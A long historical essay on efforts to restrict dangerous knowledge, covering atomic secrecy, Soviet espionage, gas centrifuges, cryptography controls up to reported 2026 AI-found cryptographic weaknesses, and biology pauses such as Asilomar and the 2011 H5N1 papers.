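By the time Groves's office had finished with the Pennsylvania manuscript, Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft, in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but legislators could not find a workable line between the two. Then news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, reports that Groves leaked the story while a congressional committee was working on the law, and that the Act's strict new category of restricted information might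 never have existed otherwise.

The Act defined Restricted Data as "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from that material. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, could release information from this category, but no official had to put information into it. On the usual reading, anything that fits the definition is "born secret", meaning that it is Restricted Data from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Quist accepts this reading and notes the odd consequence that people without a security clearance could discover something on their own and then have no right to possess it.

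Wellerstein is less sure that the law extends that far. Congress did not make clear whether "all data" included the work of private citizens, although the penalties for mishandling such data included death. The government has only once sued a publisher that refused to withhold material, over an article in *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, and it dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

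For most of the Cold War, the Atomic Energy Commission kept information out of print by asking publishers to withhold it. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to remove parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

The government relaxed its policy when it wanted a nuclear industry. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, and Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act the next year. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release information only if doing so would not harm national security. The 1954 Act required only that release pose no "undue risk", and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing. From 1955, companies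 could apply for permits to see Restricted Data for commercial use.

In 1946 Congress assumed that helping other countries build reactors would help them build bombs, but in 1954 it allowed such help, with safeguards against military use. Quist calls this an implicit acceptance of the risk that some recipients would make weapons. Asterisk's history of the spread of nuclear weapons says that the resulting trade sped up the building of plants that could make bomb fuel.

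Secrecy about the military program lasted much longer and protected more than weapons. According to Wilson, the government disclosed after the Cold War that it had never officially announced about 20% of its nuclear tests, and that researchers in the 1940s had carried out radiation experiments on patients without informed consent.

### What the Soviet Union owed to spies

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after Congress created the Restricted Data category. Soviet scientists drew on stolen secrets, published information and their own work.

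According to sources collected in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies gave the Soviet project about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately provided the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test. Having a second source reassured the scientists, who expected to be executed if the test failed, that the first was not an American trick. Compartmentalizing information gave little protection against people like Fuchs and Hall, because their work gave them legitimate access to the most important secrets. Both began spying for ideological reasons. Hall, who was 19, said he did not want the Soviet Union to face blackmail.

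Soviet scientists were well prepared to use this material. A RAND study of papers published in 1939 and 1940, reported in Time, found that Soviet nuclear physics was then as advanced as any country's. The Soviet project also had to make its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and this had taken most of the effort in the United States. Soviet authorities long denied that spies had helped. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, Russia's foreign intelligence service admits that they did but insists that Soviet physicists did most of the work. A spy agency has little reason to play down what its spies achieved, although national pride may have influenced the statement.

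The Smyth Report showed which approaches were worth trying, and spies filled in much of what its editors had cut, so we can't say what percentage each source contributed to the Soviet bomb. The espionage essay concludes that spying probably sped up the bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it. If so, the 1949 US intelligence forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 may have been a fair guess for a project without spies.

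Stolen information also weakened control of materials. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviet Union made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build but was good enough to produce plutonium. A plutonium bomb is harder to design, but the spies had supplied a working design.

In 1945, former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They thought Soviet scientists were just as able to discover the facts of physics, so secrecy could gain only a little time and would greatly harm American research. They were right that Soviet scientists could do the work, but a few years might have mattered a great deal in the early Cold War. Because spies got the main secrets, we cannot infer from the Soviet case how much time secrecy would have gained if it had held. A US weapons laboratory later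 tested part of the scientists' argument in the Nth Country Experiment, which had young physicists try to design a bomb from public sources.

### The gas centrifuge

Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium to the low level that power stations need or the high level that bombs need. The Manhattan Project gave up on them in 1944. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, helped make them work there. After his release in 1956, he explained the results to anyone in Europe and the United States who was interested (Wellerstein, 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). In 1958 and 1959 he worked on an unclassified project at the University of Virginia.

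US officials were already uneasy about the technology. They had stopped a German company from selling three centrifuges to Brazil in 1954, while the Allies still occupied West Germany. In December 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification warned in a memorandum, *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* (Marshall, 1959), that the design could help an "unfriendly nation" to make weapons. Two months later a contractor's study concluded that a small, hidden plant would not be very difficult to build, and that even a country with little industry could, with help, produce material for a weapon in about eight years.

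*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) uses declassified files to show that the United States then asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which were also developing centrifuges, to classify new research. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that anyone could control the technology but thought it "worth trying". The Germans feared that secrecy would make their civilian research look like a weapons program. All four governments agreed in 1960 and 1961, but details of the talks had already leaked. Press reports, including a front-page story in the *New York Times*, made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

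The agreement severely restricted American research. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for information about nuclear weapons. Quist reports that in the 1960s the Commission also asked four companies to stop their private centrifuge research, and they did.

In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole European centrifuge technology. Besides the stolen technology, he needed secret networks to buy parts and equipment for Pakistan's bomb. His organization later supplied equipment and designs to Iran.

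In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuge development in about 20 countries. He concluded that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without stolen designs, foreign help or materials that exporters can control. He counted 14 countries that had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov, 2014). The technology had hardly changed since the 1960s, but manufacturing had improved everywhere. Small centrifuge plants are also hard to detect. If he is right, controls on materials are weakened as well as controls on knowledge, because a country that can enrich uranium in secret does not need to buy bomb fuel.

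McCone's attempt may still have been useful. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that technology was once a real barrier and that this barrier disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s. The secrecy agreement may have helped to maintain it until then, though we can't separate the agreement's effect from the general difficulty of the engineering. Kemp's sample also includes only countries that started centrifuge programs, so we can't use it to estimate how many others never tried because the task looked too hard. He adds that some states, such as Libya, seem to have lacked the institutions to run a research program, and that restrictions on technology make this problem worse for them. Peter Jenkins, commenting on Kemp's article, reads it as a call to rely less on restricting supply and more on changing what states want.

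### Why only nine countries have the bomb

If so many countries could make bomb fuel, control of know-how can't be the main reason so few have nuclear weapons. Kemp points out that most countries with centrifuge technology, including Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build a bomb. They seem to have been satisfied with the option of building one, and to have valued good relations with the United States and other countries more than a weapon they had no urgent need for.

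Oppenheimer had favored controlling nuclear materials over controlling knowledge, and later policy moved partly in that direction. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was to check that their civilian programs stayed civilian. Asterisk compares the early treaty to a picket fence, but it became stronger after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and exporters tightened their rules. Since then, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

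Inspections had serious gaps because countries chose which sites to declare. In the 1990s inspectors learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons program. About 140 states have since accepted stricter inspections, but these are voluntary.

*Asterisk* therefore gives much of the credit to politics. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up the idea of a bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Sanctions and the threat of attack gave governments reasons not to pursue a bomb, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. A growing belief that acquiring the bomb was wrong may have mattered most, though its influence is the hardest to measure. Controls on materials helped by making a bomb slower and more expensive to build, which gave other governments time to notice and apply pressure.

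None of this did much to restrain the countries that already had large arsenals. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

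## Archives: government attempts to restrict cryptography, from the 1970s to 2026

After knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons spread, governments could still guard uranium and plutonium. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, needs no such material, because a good method is only mathematics and any computer can run it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has nevertheless tried for fifty years to limit who has the best methods.

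Much of the dispute has been about public-key cryptography. Each user has two linked keys, one public and one private, and anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can read. Web browsers and banks depend on this method because it lets two strangers communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key.

### Two secrets that held for a time

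In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, showed that secure communication without a shared key was possible in principle. He got the idea from a wartime telephone company report that described how the person receiving a call could protect it by adding noise to the line and then subtracting it. Ellis could not find a mathematical function to do the same job. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it in an evening, as Simon Singh relates in *The Code Book* (1999). In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a related method for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ published none of this and made little use of it, partly because computers were too slow.

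Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, together with a method much like Williamson's, but they did not have a full encryption scheme. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT read their paper, looked for one, and by April 1977 had found essentially the same scheme as Cocks. They published it in a journal in 1978, and it became known as RSA. GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

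Ellis's idea therefore stayed secret for about six years and Cocks's scheme for three and a half. The second period is a poor measure of how hard the scheme was to find, because the MIT group started from a published idea. Cocks found it in one evening after a colleague told him what to look for. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and it suggests that GCHQ could have kept the scheme secret only as long as it kept the idea secret. After 1978 GCHQ was concealing little except that it had been first.

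The other secret, a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis, lasted longer. An attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and looks for patterns in how the results differ, which can reveal the key. IBM's designers knew of the attack by 1974 and built a cipher to resist it. The US government adopted that cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, for banks and other civilian users. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) why IBM had kept the attack secret. After discussions with the NSA, the company decided that publishing its design reasons would reveal the attack and weaken the country's advantage over others in cryptography.

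Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, about 16 years after IBM found it. They were surprised by how well DES resisted it, and found that small changes to the cipher made it much weaker.

Those 16 years of secrecy left users of other ciphers vulnerable to the attack. Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, apparently without knowing of the attack, and Biham and Shamir could break a standard version of it on a personal computer within minutes. An intelligence agency that knew the attack might have benefited from such ciphers, but the public record does not show whether the NSA ever used the attack.

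Secrecy also made critics suspicious, and because IBM would not explain parts of DES, they guessed that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness in them. They were wrong, since those parts made the cipher strong. They had a better case when they argued that the key was too short. A declassified internal NSA history records that the agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying possible keys.

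### The confrontation with academic researchers

Until the 1970s almost nobody outside governments and their contractors did serious research in cryptography, so the NSA had little to restrain. When academics took it up, the agency first tried to control their funding. In 1977 NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, that the law gave the NSA authority over cryptography grants, but the foundation could find no such law.

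In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He warned that publishing work on encryption, or presenting it at meetings with foreigners, could break weapons export rules, which covered cryptography. The letter gave a home address, but journalists soon found that Meyer worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

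The letter had some effect, whoever was behind it. MIT delayed mailing the RSA paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it after reading about it in *Scientific American*. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted him, but that his students were in a weaker position. At a conference that October, Hellman read two students' papers aloud while the students stood silently beside him. Nobody was prosecuted, and MIT mailed the copies a few months later.

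Hellman has since questioned his motives for publishing. In *Keeping Secrets*, a 2014 Stanford Magazine article by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs, he recalls trying to work out whether publishing was right, and then being carried away by the thought of how much influence he could have. At the time, he believed he had decided on principle.

In April 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. He could have gone to prison for up to two years for discussing his invention. At about the same time, inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order covering a cheap voice scrambler. Such orders usually attract no attention because the recipients may not talk about them, but Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. It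 did not lift the Seattle order until autumn. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a mistake.

Inman then argued his case publicly, which no NSA director had done before. In a speech in January 1979, he warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptography endangered both the government's ability to read foreign messages and the security of its own. His examples were secret, so his audience had to trust him that the danger was real. He wanted a law that would let the government restrict a small core of cryptographic publications.

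At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought the two sides together in the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system instead of a law. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, the agency would explain any objection as far as it could, and a committee of five could advise on disputes. Authors could still publish whatever they liked. Davida dissented, arguing that the restrictions would damage research and that the NSA had not shown they were needed.

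The system resembled Gregory Breit's 1940 scheme for fission papers, but the scientists who took part in Breit's scheme shared his fear of Germany, while the cryptographers had no common enemy and many saw the NSA itself as the threat to private communication. Some cryptographers sent the agency their papers and others never did. The agency seldom objected, and the system faded as the field gained its own journal and regular conferences in Europe and the United States.

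A case from 1989 shows how little was left of the system. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose paper Hellman had read out, wrote a paper on fast ciphers at Xerox. The company sent it to the NSA, which asked Xerox not to publish it. One of the outside reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. Nobody was punished. As in the unilateralist's curse, one reader's dissent was enough to make the paper public, although it is hard to say that the release did harm. Publication exposed a weakness in one of the ciphers, which Biham and Shamir soon broke with differential cryptanalysis. If the NSA had seen the weakness, it had not disclosed it.

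### High walls around narrow areas

By 1982 the argument had spread beyond cryptography. Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told scientists that unless they accepted some form of review, they would face a "tidal wave" of public anger over the loss of technology to the Soviet Union. The fields he mentioned included computers, lasers and crop forecasts.

The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. Some members had security clearances and could see the intelligence. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report, the panel concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. Most came through espionage, illegal sales and legal trade. The panel recommended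 keeping strict controls only on narrow areas and relying on "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by doing better research.

The panel thought that restrictions short of classification could be justified if a piece of research met all of these conditions:

- The technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had identifiable military uses.
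- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit.
- The United States was the only source, or other countries that had the information guarded it equally well.

Most open science fails the last condition, because rivals can learn the same things elsewhere.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) turned much of this into policy in September 1985. It stated that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should use classification when national security required control. An agency that wanted secrecy would have to classify the work, preferably before it began, instead of informally pressuring authors afterwards. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive.

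It has two gaps that matter for cryptography. It left existing laws in force, including export laws, so officials could still treat encryption software as a weapon. It also gives little protection to a company's confidential work, because it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, in contrast to proprietary research.

### Export controls and what became of them

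In the 1990s the US government let Americans use any encryption at home but required a license to export strong encryption. For most of the decade, companies could readily export only products with keys of about 40 bits, which a fast computer or a few hundred ordinary ones could find by trying every possibility. Some companies, such as the browser maker Netscape, produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. Others sold only a weak version everywhere to avoid the trouble.

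In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996 without charges or an explanation. Meanwhile, MIT's publishing house had printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules treated the code as a munition when it was on a disk but did not restrict books. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages and turned them back into a working program.

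Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, with its source code, but officials told him he would need a license as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speaking before any court has found the speech unlawful. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of the case after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein.

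*Bernstein v. United States* is therefore a weaker precedent than people often assume. As in the *Progressive* case over the hydrogen bomb, the government backed down before a court made a final ruling on whether it may forbid publication. Another federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were lawful.

The new rules of January 2000 let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review, and let people post source code publicly if they notified the government. The court cases and foreign competition both contributed to this change. Lance Hoffman and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the export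 controls were losing them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. Online commerce was also growing and needed strong encryption.

The EFF still cites the case as the one that established code as speech, and privacy advocates generally regard the outcome as a victory. They also point out that the controls were still endangering Americans 15 years after the government gave them up. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

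Since about 2010 the FBI has complained of "going dark", meaning that investigators with a valid warrant cannot read the messages they seize. Officials in the 1990s had predicted roughly this. The NSA found other ways to read messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA program that cost about $250 million a year and included covertly influencing the design of commercial products.

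Inman has since changed his mind about part of the dispute. He told Stanford Magazine that had he known how much American technology foreign hackers would later steal, he would have been more interested in how quickly the academics could supply encryption to protect it. He had considered how better foreign codes would hurt the agency but had given too little weight to Americans' own need for encryption.

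The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, because a few large companies made most of those products and could not ignore the law. Slow computers and indifferent customers also contributed to the delay, so we can't say how much of it the controls caused. Attempts to restrain academics, who had no products to license and strong reasons to publish, achieved much less.

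### The weaknesses found by AI in 2026

By 2026, AI models had become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in codes, and the companies that built them chose to withhold some of the findings.

The withheld findings concern older cryptographic methods that people use every day, and are easy to confuse with research on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on November 30. Lattice cryptography is the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI companies*, reports that independent cryptographers found the published attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical.

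The government confirmed on December 2 that those findings existed. In a joint statement, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for a faster upgrade of the country's digital infrastructure. The NSA separately told owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, partly because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. It did not name the companies or the vulnerable algorithms.

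Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, went a little further, telling the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). He too saw no immediate threat.

OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves on December 5. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they announced no pause in research.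 Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The reports of a pause come from people who have not given their names:

- On December 3 the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this.
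- On December 6 Axios published VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, which does not identify its sources. According to this account, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been talking privately with the government since the summer. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could if they spent enough computing power on it. The administration asked them to pause, in part for fear that China would steal the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.
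- Two people told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. Their account appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They also described rules that the agency was considering, among them security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result.

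Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to supporting these accounts on the record when he said on a podcast that encryption was a special case, and that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". His remarks imply some official direction, though not necessarily a pause.

The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to protect their technology and staff from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026). But DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The reply and the reports could both be accurate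 if the NSA asked for a halt in one field and does not count that as slowing technology. The same Axios article claims that the agency sometimes delays unreleased AI models.

Supporters and critics of the reported pause disagree mainly about how long the secret can last. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, wrote in Fortune on December 4 that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because adversaries would keep looking. OpenAI and Anthropic cited this argument while keeping their own methods secret. That is consistent, because a company can continue research and withhold the results while defenders still learn which codes to replace, which they would not learn if the research paused.

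The two companies' separate discoveries are evidence for Goldwasser's view. If two groups found weaknesses within months of each other, a third with a similar model might well do the same. Google has recommended that organizations finish moving to post-quantum encryption by 2029, roughly three years away. Under the survival formula, a secret that outsiders would take one year on average to rediscover has a 5% chance of lasting three years, while one that would take five years has a 55% chance. Nobody has published a real estimate of the rediscovery rate. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones, which would point to the 5% figure. But the attacks may need more computing power than most adversaries have, in which case rediscovery would not lead to harm immediately.

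Even a partial warning gave outsiders clues to what it left out, the same problem Norris Bradbury saw in censoring the Pennsylvania physicists' manuscript. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), describes how one respected programmer inferred which widely used type of encryption was affected from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out. Another expert reported hearing much the same from a reliable source. Neither account is confirmed.

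Soghoian's main complaint is that people without solid information panic and may rush an upgrade that needs careful testing. NIST, the government's standards body, issued one short statement, which named no vulnerable algorithm. Cryptographers who had been told the details were, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them for its own use, as it may have done with differential cryptanalysis. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If it did, the country could have started replacing the vulnerable codes earlier and more cheaply. VandeHei, by contrast, calls the government's conduct "smart, proactive thinking".

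The NSA has an advantage it lacked in 1977, because these discoveries came from models that only a few companies can build, whereas Diffie and Hellman needed little more than paper and time. Those companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which makes them easier to restrain than professors, as browser makers were in the 1990s. The agency has no such leverage over foreign developers, and Soghoian told Reuters that they would carry out the research Americans could not.

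Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments have rarely demanded security clearances for theoretical science, and AI companies employ many foreigners who could not easily get them. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work. Quist found the same consequence odd in the law on nuclear secrets.

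## Case reports: biologists who paused research or withheld results

In biology, requests for restraint have come from the researchers themselves more often than in cryptography, where a government agency asked researchers to hold back and many resisted. The biologists who made these requests have usually worried about accidents at least as much as about enemies.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine DNA from a common gut bacterium with DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned to object that the bacterium also lives in people. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and then postponed the riskiest step.

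By 1973 a new technique let scientists join DNA from almost any two organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. At a conference that June, researchers voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a few colleagues in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

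According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, they asked scientists everywhere that July to put off two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and those that used DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses. For a third kind, which involved ordinary animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that every laboratory observed the pause, although many scientists disliked it. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of the episode as a possible model for AI safety, also found that everyone complied.

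About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end it without strict rules. On the last evening, a law professor explained how the courts might treat a scientist whose experiment hurt someone, which frightened many of the participants. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and resume work with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson, opposed the final statement.

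The safeguards depended on how dangerous an experiment seemed. They included physical containment, which meant working in a more secure laboratory, and biological containment, which meant using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed that some experiments should still not go ahead. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

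*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces how the NIH then loosened the rules. By 1978 officials had concluded that the rules were stricter than necessary, and that December they issued a new version with a procedure for further changes. They relaxed the rules twice in 1980. In July 1981 they exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium, which about 80% of all studies used. Two scientists, one of them an organizer of Asilomar, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

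#### Why the pause held

The pause lasted only seven months, and scientists knew from the start that a meeting would review it. It also covered few experiments, and Grace notes that the organizers kept it narrow partly so that others would accept it. The field was small, its most respected members had signed the call, and they were asking for limits on their own work. Many scientists also feared that the government would impose something worse if they did nothing.

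Shared funders mattered more for the later guidelines than for the 1974 pause. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that most of the money for this research came from the federal government, so anyone who broke the guidelines risked losing a grant. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorization, and the NIH penalized him through his grants. Nobody enforced the 1974 pause through grants, so it must have depended mainly on reputation and social pressure. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines but, according to Grace, followed them more rigorously than most academic institutions.

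It also helped that the field did not yet seem to be about money, which was partly luck. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that a few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the other participants had known, their attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. Berg later doubted that the same approach would work on newer disputes in biology, where commercial interests are stronger and people disagree about ethics as well as safety.

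#### What Asilomar left out

Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the meeting an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this research wisely on their own. The letter asked them to extend the pause until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed it. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Grace also found that scientists tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe, which is a good reason to include outsiders. The NIH eventually widened its committee, adding 14 members in December 1978, six of whom were not biologists. But in an editorial summarized in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy argues that scientists' admiration for Asilomar may have made it harder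 for them to take public concerns seriously.

The organizers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say this was deliberate, because time was short and these applications seemed remote. Weapons also seemed to be covered by the international ban of 1972, and Johnson reports that the NIH committee gave this reason in 1982 for not adding its own ban. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty but was secretly breaking it. According to Cobb, members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the weapons program.

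We can't tell whether Asilomar prevented any harm. Thirty years later, Berg knew of no documented danger to public health from recombinant DNA, and he accepted that the scientists who had seen no special risk were right. Walters estimates that the rules set the field back by two or three years at most. The case is better evidence that scientists can relax restrictions as they learn more, though the rules made this harder by limiting the experiments that would have measured the risk. Walters thinks the main mistake was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision.

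### The bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Both groups had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research. The groups wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic and what health officials should watch for.

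The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals in December 2011 to publish the conclusions but remove the experimental details. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* gives two reasons for the request: terrorists might use the information, and more laboratories might start working on the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely. The request was not binding, but the NIH, which had paid for both studies, agreed with it, and both journals held the papers back.

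In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work so that governments and scientists could discuss it. They later extended the pause to a year. Unlike the scientists of 1974, they stopped after the main experiments were finished, so the pause could prevent follow-up work but didn't resolve what to do about the two papers.

#### Why the journals could not send the details to selected readers

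The board wanted scientists and health officials who needed the missing details to be able to get them. The journals agreed in principle to cut the papers if the US government set up a system for this, as Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports. The government never did, for several reasons:

- Nobody had the job of deciding who qualified. The readers with the best claim included flu laboratories in many countries, and no organization had the authority to vet them all.
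- American law made a middle course difficult. The papers were unclassified, so people could use freedom-of-information law to request copies that the government held. Export rules exempt research that is openly published, but the removed sections would have lost that protection, and sending them abroad might have required licenses.
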